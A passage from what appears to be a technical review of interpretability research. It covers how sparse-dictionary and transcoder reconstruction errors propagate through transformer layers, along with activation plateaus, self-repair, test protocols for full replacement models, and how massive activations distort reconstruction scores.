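|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw a vector with no preferred orientation |
| Toward another activation | Subtract the current activation from one that the model produced on other text |
| Real mixture | Subtract one activation from another, both from other text |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Draw two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and subtract one from the other |
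| Feature | Take the decoder vector of one dictionary feature |
| Dictionary error | Subtract the activation from its reconstruction |

The covariance describes how much activations vary in each direction, so a covariance-matched vector varies in the same directions as real activations but has none of their finer structure.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared these directions at layer 6 on about 2 million tokens. For perturbations of equal length, isotropic vectors changed the next-token probabilities much less than covariance-matched mixtures did. Moving toward another activation changed them more than either kind of mixture. Moving in that direction, $x'-x$, removes what the model currently represents as well as adding something new. A dictionary error doesn't necessarily remove the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim argue that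 the mixtures are the fairer comparison.

All feature directions had a larger effect than isotropic vectors, but some had a smaller effect than the covariance-matched mixtures. Features from sparser dictionaries had stronger effects.

### Activation plateaus

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested whether a model damps small changes to the activations it produces. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation at layer 1 in random directions. As a baseline, they applied the same perturbations to random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

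Around real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Heimersheim and Mendel call this flat region an activation plateau. The artificial activations had no plateau. KL produces a flat start by itself, but that can't explain the difference because both curves used KL.

Giglemiani and colleagues found the same contrast using the distance at the final layer. On that measure, the plateau is a gentle slope followed by a sharp rise. Lee also notes, in a longer write-up of the GPT-2 experiments (2024), that the late-layer distance grows in proportion to a small perturbation. The layers therefore still pass on some of a small error on a plateau, but less than they would elsewhere.

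Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, describe the same phenomenon on a larger scale. They found regions of activation space in which the output hardly changes, separated by boundaries where it changes quickly. Activations from similar prompts tend to share a region. The regions appear during training and become sharper as training continues and in larger models. A small error could therefore have a large effect if the activation lies near a boundary, even in a model that is robust on average.

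Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations out of SAE features. Their best version matched real activations in how often the features fire and in the angles between those features. Perturbing a real activation toward these artificial ones caused a sharp rise at nearly the same distance as perturbing it toward another real activation. But the plateau around an artificial activation was weaker than the plateau around a real one, and SAE reconstruction error explained very little of this gap. Artificial activations may therefore be more sensitive to perturbation than real ones.

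### Why models might correct errors

The plateau experiments began as a test of a theory about superposition. Superposition makes feature directions overlap, so each active feature produces a faint false reading of many others. Without correction, these false readings would feed into the next layer's calculations and build up.

A threshold is one form of correction. A random unit vector in 768 dimensions typically has a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude with a given feature direction, while a unit vector along the feature has a dot product of 1. If later layers ignored dot products below 0.1, they would discard the random vector and still respond to the feature. The theory therefore predicts plateaus around real activations and greater sensitivity along feature directions.

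The second prediction has less support than the first. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement toward another real activation than toward an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim later found almost no difference between real and covariance-matched mixtures, which suggests that the original result came largely from subtracting the original activation. Heimersheim has since added a note saying he is less confident in that result.

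Plateaus don't prove the theory either. A commenter on the original post argued that plateaus would appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction still seemed necessary. He also concedes in his post that the baseline result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it would never produce.

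Later experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, tested which parts of the network create plateaus. They gradually moved the last token's activation from its value in one prompt to its value in another that differed only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. For others, it changed steadily. Where plateaus appeared, each additional layer made them flatter and the switch between them sharper.

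The experimenters then held one type of block constant by setting its output at every layer to its average over the whole path. Doing this to the attention blocks hardly changed the curves, but doing it to the MLPs removed the plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest where the output switched.

Nearly identical plateaus appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so plateaus don't require LayerNorm. That version was an ordinary GPT-2 trained further to work without it, so LayerNorm may still contribute to plateaus in models that have it.

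Transcoders replace the blocks that produce the plateaus. To preserve a plateau, a transcoder would have to match the MLP's weak response to small changes, but a loss that only compares outputs on real activations doesn't directly reward this.

### The dispute over dictionary errors

In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that SAE errors tend to change the model's output more than random errors of the same size. It compared replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction and replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. For SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

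The gap between SAE errors and random errors in the residual stream remained above twofold when only a single token's activation changed, so SAE errors reinforcing each other across tokens can't fully explain it. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few extreme cases weren't responsible either. Still, many reconstructions did about as much damage as random noise, while others did far more.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap between SAE error and isotropic noise. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the isotropic noise with real or covariance-matched mixtures of the same length. At layer 6, the SAE error and the covariance-matched mixture caused nearly the same KL divergence across a range of SAE sparsity levels. At other layers, the SAE error was sometimes more harmful than the mixture and sometimes less, and they could not explain the variation.

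With the new baseline, there is no longer evidence that SAE errors are worse than other realistic disturbances, but that doesn't make them harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. An SAE error that does as much damage as this difference disturbs the model in directions it uses. In GPT-2's residual stream, estimating the effect of a dictionary's error by injecting isotropic noise of the same size gives a result two to four times too small. Injecting the error itself avoids the problem and takes no more compute.

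An error's length can also overstate its effect. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's final output instead of the activation alone. These SAEs' errors were long but had little effect at first. The KL divergence rose sharply when the error vectors were extended past a length of about 50. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

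All these comparisons of SAE errors with matched noise used GPT-2 small, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a large modern model.

### Tests on larger models

Plateaus do occur in newer models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the resulting distance at the second-to-last layer. They found likely feature directions by averaging the difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

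If the model corrects errors feature by feature, a mixture of two features should have less effect than either feature alone at the same total size. For each pair, they found how far the activation had to move before the response crossed a threshold, both along each direction alone ($s_1$ and $s_2$) and along mixtures of the two. They then fitted an exponent $p$:

$$\left(\frac{c_1}{s_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{c_2}{s_2}\right)^p=1$$

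Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the distances a mixture has moved along the two directions when it crosses the threshold. At $p=2$, the model treats mixtures and pure directions alike. A higher $p$ means a mixture has to be larger to cross the threshold.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts, 2.19 for SAE features, and 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. For directions from matched prompts, $p$ stayed above 2 in all six models. Gradually rotating these directions toward random ones brought $p$ down to 2.

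This is better evidence for feature-specific correction than the GPT-2 results, because the randomly paired differences have the same covariance as the matched ones. But the effect is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, $p=2.3$ means that an even mixture of them needs a displacement (measured by the sine of the angle) only about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect, since $2^{1/2-1/p} \approx 1.05$. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which makes the required displacement 12% to 15% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect that imperfect feature directions make the measured $p$ too low. They also caution that $p>2$ doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, and that a general robustness learned in training could also produce plateaus.

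*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of damping in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. In these families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so it can't be what causes GPT-2's plateaus.

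To test for a causal link, they scaled one layer's output up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to that output rose and fell almost in proportion. They then used the next layer's Jacobian, $J$, to see which directions it opposes. If a disturbance lies along an eigenvector of the symmetrized Jacobian, $(J+J^\top)/2$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies its size in that direction by $1+\lambda$. The strongest directions in the earlier layer's output clustered around $\lambda=-1$, where the next layer cancels the disturbance, and around $\lambda=0.5$, where it makes the disturbance 50% larger.

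The same layer can therefore remove one part of a dictionary's error and amplify another. The symmetrized Jacobian describes only the response along a disturbance's original direction, so a layer may completely cancel the disturbance in that direction and still add a new one perpendicular to it.

Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards. Apart from the quantization experiments, which tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, few experiments have measured how larger models respond to a controlled disturbance.

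### Self-repair

Another way to disturb a model is to ablate a component, which means deleting its output or replacing it with output from unrelated text. A component's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of a chosen token. If no later component responded, ablation would lower the logit by exactly that amount. The actual drop is often smaller, and researchers call the difference self-repair:

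$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 is missing and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family responds when an attention layer is ablated, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally push down the leading answer, pushed it down less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

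Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without it.

Part of the repair requires no response from any later component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a scale factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything else counts for more. Leaving out all other responses,

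$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If $S/S'=1.02$, removing a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

They doubted that the rest had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's judgment about whether a statement is true. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied it in steps. They set a dose $\lambda$ to 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint between the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 for the value from the opposite version.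 They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the judgment:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Most components followed a straight line. A backup that switches on only after damage would instead produce a curve that stays flat and then rises. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±½ with a median error of 9% of the response range.

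A component with a negative slope already works against the original signal in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, the opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. In the error recursion, this is an ordinary negative response in the Jacobian, like the layer-by-layer corrections that Patrawala and colleagues measured. The result covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for attention heads.

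It might seem that larger models would repair themselves better. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite in Pythia, a family of models that all trained on the same data. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They ablated the heads that retrieve the name, adjusting the damage so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. They also ran a version that held the main responding heads at their normal outputs. All values are in logits:

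| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models slightly overcompensated, so ablation alone would make their retrieval heads look useless or even harmful. The three largest made up for less than half of what the ablation removed. Much of the difference comes from heads that normally lower the answer's logit. These heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model can recover less by reducing this suppression. The last column shows that the larger models still respond to the damage, but their responses restore less of the answer's logit.

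A model can damp scattered noise well and still be poor at rebuilding a missing signal, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that larger models accumulate less quantization error. Quantizing a whole model adds many small errors throughout the network, while Gupta and colleagues removed one specific signal. When Gupta and colleagues quantized only the retrieval heads to 4 bits, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest.

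A dictionary can introduce scattered noise or leave out a feature that the model needs. If later layers compensate for a missing feature, the output barely changes, so the KL divergence stays low even though the dictionary has lost part of the mechanism that the researcher wants to trace. Holding the responding components at their normal values, as Gupta and colleagues did, can reveal the loss.

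## Testing a model with every layer replaced at once

In most of the experiments above, researchers disturbed part of a model and left the later layers intact. In a replacement model, a transcoder replaces every MLP, so the later layers that process an error are approximations too. To measure how much error builds up, researchers have to run the whole replacement model and compare its output with the original's. The result depends on which activations each transcoder receives during the test.

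### Three test protocols

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compare three ways to run the test:

- The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP and leaves the rest of the model unmodified. The researcher repeats this for each layer and averages the results.
- The clean-input protocol replaces every MLP, but each transcoder's encoder reads the residual stream from a run of the original model.
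- The error-propagating protocol replaces every MLP, and each encoder reads the replacement model's own residual stream, which contains the errors of all earlier layers.

Only the error-propagating protocol tests a replacement that runs on its own. The clean-input protocol gives each transcoder the original model's activations, so the transcoders' errors add up in the final stream but don't change any transcoder's input. If every transcoder exactly matched the MLP it replaces, all three protocols would reproduce the original output.

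A model with two layers, no attention and a residual stream of one number shows how the results can differ. The input is 1. The first MLP adds 2.0, which makes 3.0, and the second adds 4.0, so the true result is 7.0. Transcoder 1 outputs 1.7 instead of 2.0, which changes the second layer's input from 3.0 to 2.7. Transcoder 2 outputs 3.6 on 3.0 but 2.9 on 2.7. For the single-layer test, we assume the real second MLP outputs 3.7 on 2.7.

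| Test | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Single-layer, layer 1 replaced | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Single-layer, layer 2 replaced | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Clean-input | 1.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 | −0.7 |
| Error-propagating | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 | −1.4 |

With clean inputs, the total error is −0.7, the sum of the two reconstruction errors, −0.3 and −0.4. When errors propagate, the total doubles to −1.4, because a 0.3 drop in transcoder 2's input lowers its output by 0.7. The real MLP's output would have fallen by only 0.3. The other 0.4 comes from the transcoder's wrong slope, which its reconstruction score doesn't measure.

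Propagation can also reduce the final error. If transcoder 2 output 4.0 on the altered input, the error-propagating result would be 6.7, closer to the true value than the clean-input result of 6.3.

### Transcoders that offset each other's errors

Bushnaq and colleagues used these protocols for training as well as testing. They first trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for it, with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. Instead of the usual reconstruction loss, they used only the KL divergence between the final next-token distributions.

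They trained some sets of transcoders jointly with clean inputs and others jointly with propagating errors. They then measured how far each set raised the cross-entropy above the original model's 2.71. For per-layer transcoders, the rises were:

| Joint training | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagating errors |
|---|---|---|
| With clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With propagating errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

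Cross-layer transcoders followed the same pattern. Even the matched results represent a real loss of ability. A rise of 0.31 brings the cross-entropy to 3.02, the level the original model had reached after only 8% of its training compute. A rise of 2.9 is much worse, reducing the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about an eighteenth of what it was.

Accumulating error can't explain all the results in the table. Transcoders trained with propagating errors did far worse when they received the original model's activations, which contain no errors. A transcoder that had learned its MLP's function should do at least as well on those inputs.

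Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that jointly trained transcoders learn to offset each other's errors. In the two-layer example, suppose training adjusts transcoder 2 until the final result is right. When errors propagate, transcoder 2 receives the altered input of 2.7 and must output 4.3, because 1 + 1.7 + 4.3 = 7.0. The real MLP would output 3.7 for that input. The matched test now shows no error, although neither transcoder reproduces its MLP.

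They also trained per-layer transcoders one at a time, each inside an otherwise intact model, so none could learn to rely on the errors of others. Inserting one of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.13 to 0.19, averaged over layers, and inserting all four together raised it by about 0.56 to 0.99. The transcoders trained jointly on clean inputs raised it by 2.9 to 3.5. Neither kind had received altered activations in training, so unfamiliar inputs alone don't explain the much larger increase from the jointly trained ones.

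The separately trained transcoders also give a rough idea of how the errors combine. Using them all at once raised the loss by roughly 3 to 8 times as much as using one did on average. For small changes in the logits, the expected rise in loss grows with the square of the change, so four equal errors in unrelated directions would give about 4 times the single-layer rise, and four aligned errors would give 16 times. The measured range is closer to what unrelated errors would produce without much amplification, though the rule is imprecise for rises this large.

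Most published transcoders are trained with the ordinary reconstruction loss, which gives little reward for offsetting errors elsewhere. They may therefore show less of this effect, but the table doesn't measure how much less. When transcoders are instead trained on the model's final output, a good score under the training protocol is weak evidence that they reproduce the MLPs. Testing them under another protocol is an easy check. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, which decomposes the model's weights instead of replacing its MLPs, passed this check with rises of 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols.

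Four layers are too few to show how error depends on depth, because an error from the first layer passes through only three more. If each of those amplified the error by 5%, it would grow by 16%, and if each damped it by 10%, it would shrink by 27%. In the earlier 32-layer example, the same rates multiplied a first-layer error by 4.5 or reduced it to 4% of its original size. The experiment also tested only one depth, so it can't show whether the rise in loss levels off or accelerates as models get deeper.

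### The 50% result for an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues ran the best-known test with every layer replaced. Their 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced 17 MLPs. Attention ran normally on the altered stream, so errors from earlier layers could affect later ones. With the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the model's top-ranked token matched the original model's on 50% of the selected prompts. Smaller CLTs matched less often, and per-layer transcoders did worse than CLTs.

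The test counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes tokens that are easy to predict, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

The limit also keeps many cases where the top two tokens are nearly tied. If the original model gives them probabilities of 45% and 40%, a change of 0.12 in the difference between their logits is enough to reverse their order. If the top token has 79%, the runner-up has at most 21%, and reversing them takes a change of at least 1.3. A disagreement can therefore mean that the replacement came very close or that it completely failed to reproduce the computation, and top-1 agreement counts both the same.

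*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still cites this result, but describes it as agreement on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile. This omits the selection and makes the replacement look worse than it was.

The same CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. These errors needn't have grown across layers to change half the predictions. If the 11.5% is a share of squared length, as the training loss suggests, a typical error is about a third as long as the output it belongs to, because $\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$. If the 17 MLP outputs also have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, and their errors do too, the total output and the total error both grow with $\sqrt{17}$. The total error then remains about a third as long as the MLPs' total contribution.

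An error that large could reverse many close rankings even without amplification. Ameisen and colleagues warn that reconstruction errors can compound across layers, and the errors here probably did to some extent. Running the same CLT with clean inputs would show how much of the disagreement comes from propagated errors.

Larger models are harder to reconstruct. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features and used 235 per token, but its reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

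### Other language models

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, replaced every MLP in a version of Pythia-410M with a transcoder. The model predicts a cell's type from a list of its genes, ordered by how active they are. Replacing the MLPs raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing them raised it to 12.67. The KL divergence from the original model was 2.41 with transcoders and 10.52 with no MLPs.

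On a scale where the model without MLPs scores 0% and the original scores 100%, the transcoders score 79%. This score makes the replacement look better than it is, because almost any replacement looks good next to the model without MLPs. That model's loss is higher than the roughly 10.8 it would get by giving the same probability to each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. With the transcoders, the loss rises by 2.15, which means that the correct token's probability falls, on a geometric average, to about a ninth of its original value.

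A test on a newer and larger model found no sign that replaced layers depend on each other's errors. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model to reason at length. Each adapter is a transcoder that runs alongside an MLP from before fine-tuning and approximates how fine-tuning changed that MLP. The experimenters replaced various subsets of layers with adapter layers. Every subset they tried gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all the layers, and the divergence fell steadily as they used fewer adapters.

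If later adapters had learned to offset the errors of earlier ones, using only some of the adapters should have spoiled the match. It didn't, which is good evidence against strong compensation. This doesn't show that a full set of ordinary transcoders would do as well, because the old MLPs still perform most of the computation and the adapters only supply the difference.

The same experiment shows how much top-1 agreement depends on which tokens are counted. The model before fine-tuning, with no adapters, ranked the same token first as the fine-tuned model on about 61% of 5 million unfiltered tokens, compared with 50% for Ameisen and colleagues' best CLT on harder tokens.

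### Image models

Researchers can learn more about depth by replacing a growing span of layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* does this for CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model that matches pictures to text labels. The model cuts a picture into patches and gives each patch a token. It also adds a class token, whose final state determines the label. The transcoders learned from the original model's activations, and the tests let errors propagate. Accuracy, in percent, fell as the span reached further back:

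| Layers replaced (numbered 0 to 11) | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| 10 to 11 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| 7 to 11 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| 3 to 11 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| 0 to 11 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 53.9 | 51.1 |

Replacing the last five layers barely lowers the score, while replacing all twelve lowers it by 8 to 12 points. The wider spans include both more layers and earlier ones, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their position. Replacing only layers 0 to 4 would help separate them.

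Reconstruction quality doesn't explain which replacements reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the CLT reconstructed layers 7 to 9 worst, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, compared with at least 0.96 for layer 0. Replacing the span that contains layers 7 to 9 didn't reduce accuracy, but extending the replacement from layer 3 back to layer 0 lowered it by 3.7 points. Errors from early layers pass through more transcoders, which could explain the loss. The computations in early layers may also be more sensitive to error.

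Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from replacing the MLPs at the patch tokens. When the experimenters replaced them only at the class token, accuracy stayed at the original level even with all twelve layers replaced. They suggest that the class token is less sensitive to an error at any single layer because it draws on many layers. Another likely reason is that the patch tokens still go through the original MLPs in this test, so attention keeps supplying the class token with nearly correct information.

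Small differences in reconstruction can become large differences in accuracy when every layer is replaced. The experimenters compared two types of CLT on ImageNet-100 for a related model, ViT-B/16, whose original accuracy is 84.3%. On average, the first type left 5% of the variance unexplained and the second left 9%. Replacing every layer lowered the model's accuracy by 1.2 points with the first type and 13.6 points with the second.

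Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did slightly worse than per-layer transcoders when they replaced every layer of ViT-B/32, the opposite of what Ameisen and colleagues found in their language model. This may be partly because a wrong activation in an early CLT feature directly affects every later layer that the feature writes to. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of fidelity. In several tests the replacement model was more accurate than the original, which is only possible if their outputs differed.

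*DifFRACT* tests a longer computation in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Each step runs the same network on the previous step's result. The transcoders replaced 32 MLPs, one for text and one for the image in each of 16 blocks. Another 41 blocks kept their original MLPs.

Across 512 prompts, the final latents (the compressed form of the picture) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original model's, which leaves at least 39% of the original latents' squared length unaccounted for. Individually, the transcoders left between 4% and 30% of the variance unexplained for the image and about 1% or less for the text. In the ten published examples, the replacement kept the overall composition and style but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

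These percentages have different denominators, so they don't prove that the error grew. The intact blocks could also have partly corrected the error or increased it. The cosine would be easier to judge next to a reference value, such as the similarity between two images the original model makes from the same prompt but different noise.

### How very large activations distort reconstruction scores

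Transcoders can score well on reconstruction and still be poor replacements, partly because some of what they reconstruct has no effect on the output, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found. A few very large activations can also dominate the score.

Many transformers produce massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest. They occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first one. Attention heads attend to these tokens when no other token is useful. Because variance depends on squared size, a handful of these tokens can supply most of the variance in a dataset, nearly all of it along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

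Suppose that the first principal component (PC1) holds 99% of the variance. A dictionary that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and captured nothing else would have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of only 0.01, but it would lose everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in the middle layers of language models, where PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is PC1's share, the FVU splits into two parts:

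$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

This approximation matched the measurements to within 0.2%. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the reported score understated the remaining error about 890-fold. The problem also occurs in DINOv2, a vision transformer, where 1.3% of the total variance was unexplained, compared with 34.3% of the variance outside PC1.

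The gap between total FVU and FVU outside PC1 varies widely across published dictionaries. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the FVU outside PC1 was typically 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as high, and for Qwen Scope about 99 times as high. Removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths brought the Qwen Scope ratio down to about 1.03 in the layers tested. Qwen Scope's training data excluded extreme activations, so the high ratio comes mostly from tokens the dictionaries were not trained on.

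Delisle and Tan tested SAEs and related dictionaries that reconstruct activations, not transcoders. But early MLPs write the massive activations into the residual stream, so a transcoder for one of those MLPs has the same outliers in its target. The MLPs in FLUX.1 also have extreme outputs. Their root-mean-square size ranged from 0.43 to 5.61 across blocks and steps, but the largest single values reached about 1,500.

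Leaving out the first token isn't always enough to fix the score. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. It is safer to compute PC1 from the activations being scored and report both the total FVU and the FVU with PC1 removed.

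## Choosing and training approximations that accumulate less error

An approximation adds to the final error in two ways. It makes a new error at its own layer, and it may respond wrongly to the errors it inherits. If we measure the new error $\varepsilon_\ell$ on the true input, the recursion separates the two:

$$e_\ell \approx (I+\hat{J}_\ell)\,e_{\ell-1}+\varepsilon_\ell$$

Here $\hat{J}_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the approximation. Most training methods minimize only $\varepsilon_\ell$. Bringing $\hat{J}_\ell$ closer to the original layer's Jacobian could also help, because trained layers tend to cancel part of the error from earlier layers.

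### Larger and denser dictionaries

The simplest way to shrink the new error is to give the dictionary more features. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reconstruction error fell with size in both models, while the number of active features stayed about the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. The larger dictionaries also trained for more steps, so size alone doesn't account for the improvement.

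To first order, halving every layer's new error halves the final error, whatever later layers do to it. But reconstruction scores measure the error's squared length, so halving the error means cutting the score to a quarter. For the largest Haiku dictionary, the score would have to fall from 21.7% to about 5.4%.

A researcher can also lower the sparsity penalty so that more features are active on each token. This reduces the error without adding parameters, but every extra active feature adds another node to read in the trace.

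Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how width trades off against the number of active units, though in complete language models instead of dictionaries. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories. In most of them, each MLP passes on only its $K$ strongest neurons. The final loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

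where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the size of the residual stream. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. A dictionary fitted to a finished model need not follow the same formula.

Each MLP output in these models is exactly a sum of $K$ known neuron vectors, so the models also allow a direct test of whether a dictionary that reconstructs outputs accurately has found the right vectors. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder the true number of neurons and the true $K$ of 8. Its normalized squared error was 1%, compared with 3.8% for an SAE on the same MLP's output. Yet the true output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71 with their closest match in the transcoder, and 0.47 with their closest match in the SAE. Rare neurons may explain part of the gap between accurate reconstruction and these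 weaker matches, because they affect the average similarity as much as common neurons do but barely affect the reconstruction score.

Making a dictionary larger doesn't necessarily fix this. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as stable if the second run contained a close match:

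| Features in the dictionary | Stable features | Stable features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Most features in a large dictionary therefore depend on the random initialization. They may improve the reconstruction without corresponding to anything specific in the MLP. If so, there is little reason to expect them to make the reconstruction's slope more accurate.

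### Cross-layer transcoders

When a concept persists through many layers, per-layer transcoders have to detect it again at each one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. One missing feature breaks such a chain, so if each feature were independently missed 5% of the time, a chain of seven would break about 30% of the time. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead detected Copenhagen at layer 1 and wrote its effects directly to the later layers.

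Detecting a concept once, with a single feature, leaves fewer chances to miss it, but a wrong activation affects every layer the feature writes to. If the feature's decoder vectors at those layers are similar, the errors point in the same direction and their lengths add.

A CLT is also much larger, because each feature needs a decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. With $L$ layers, $N$ features per layer and a stream of $d$ dimensions, the encoders and decoders together have

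$$NdL+\frac{NdL(L+1)}{2}$$

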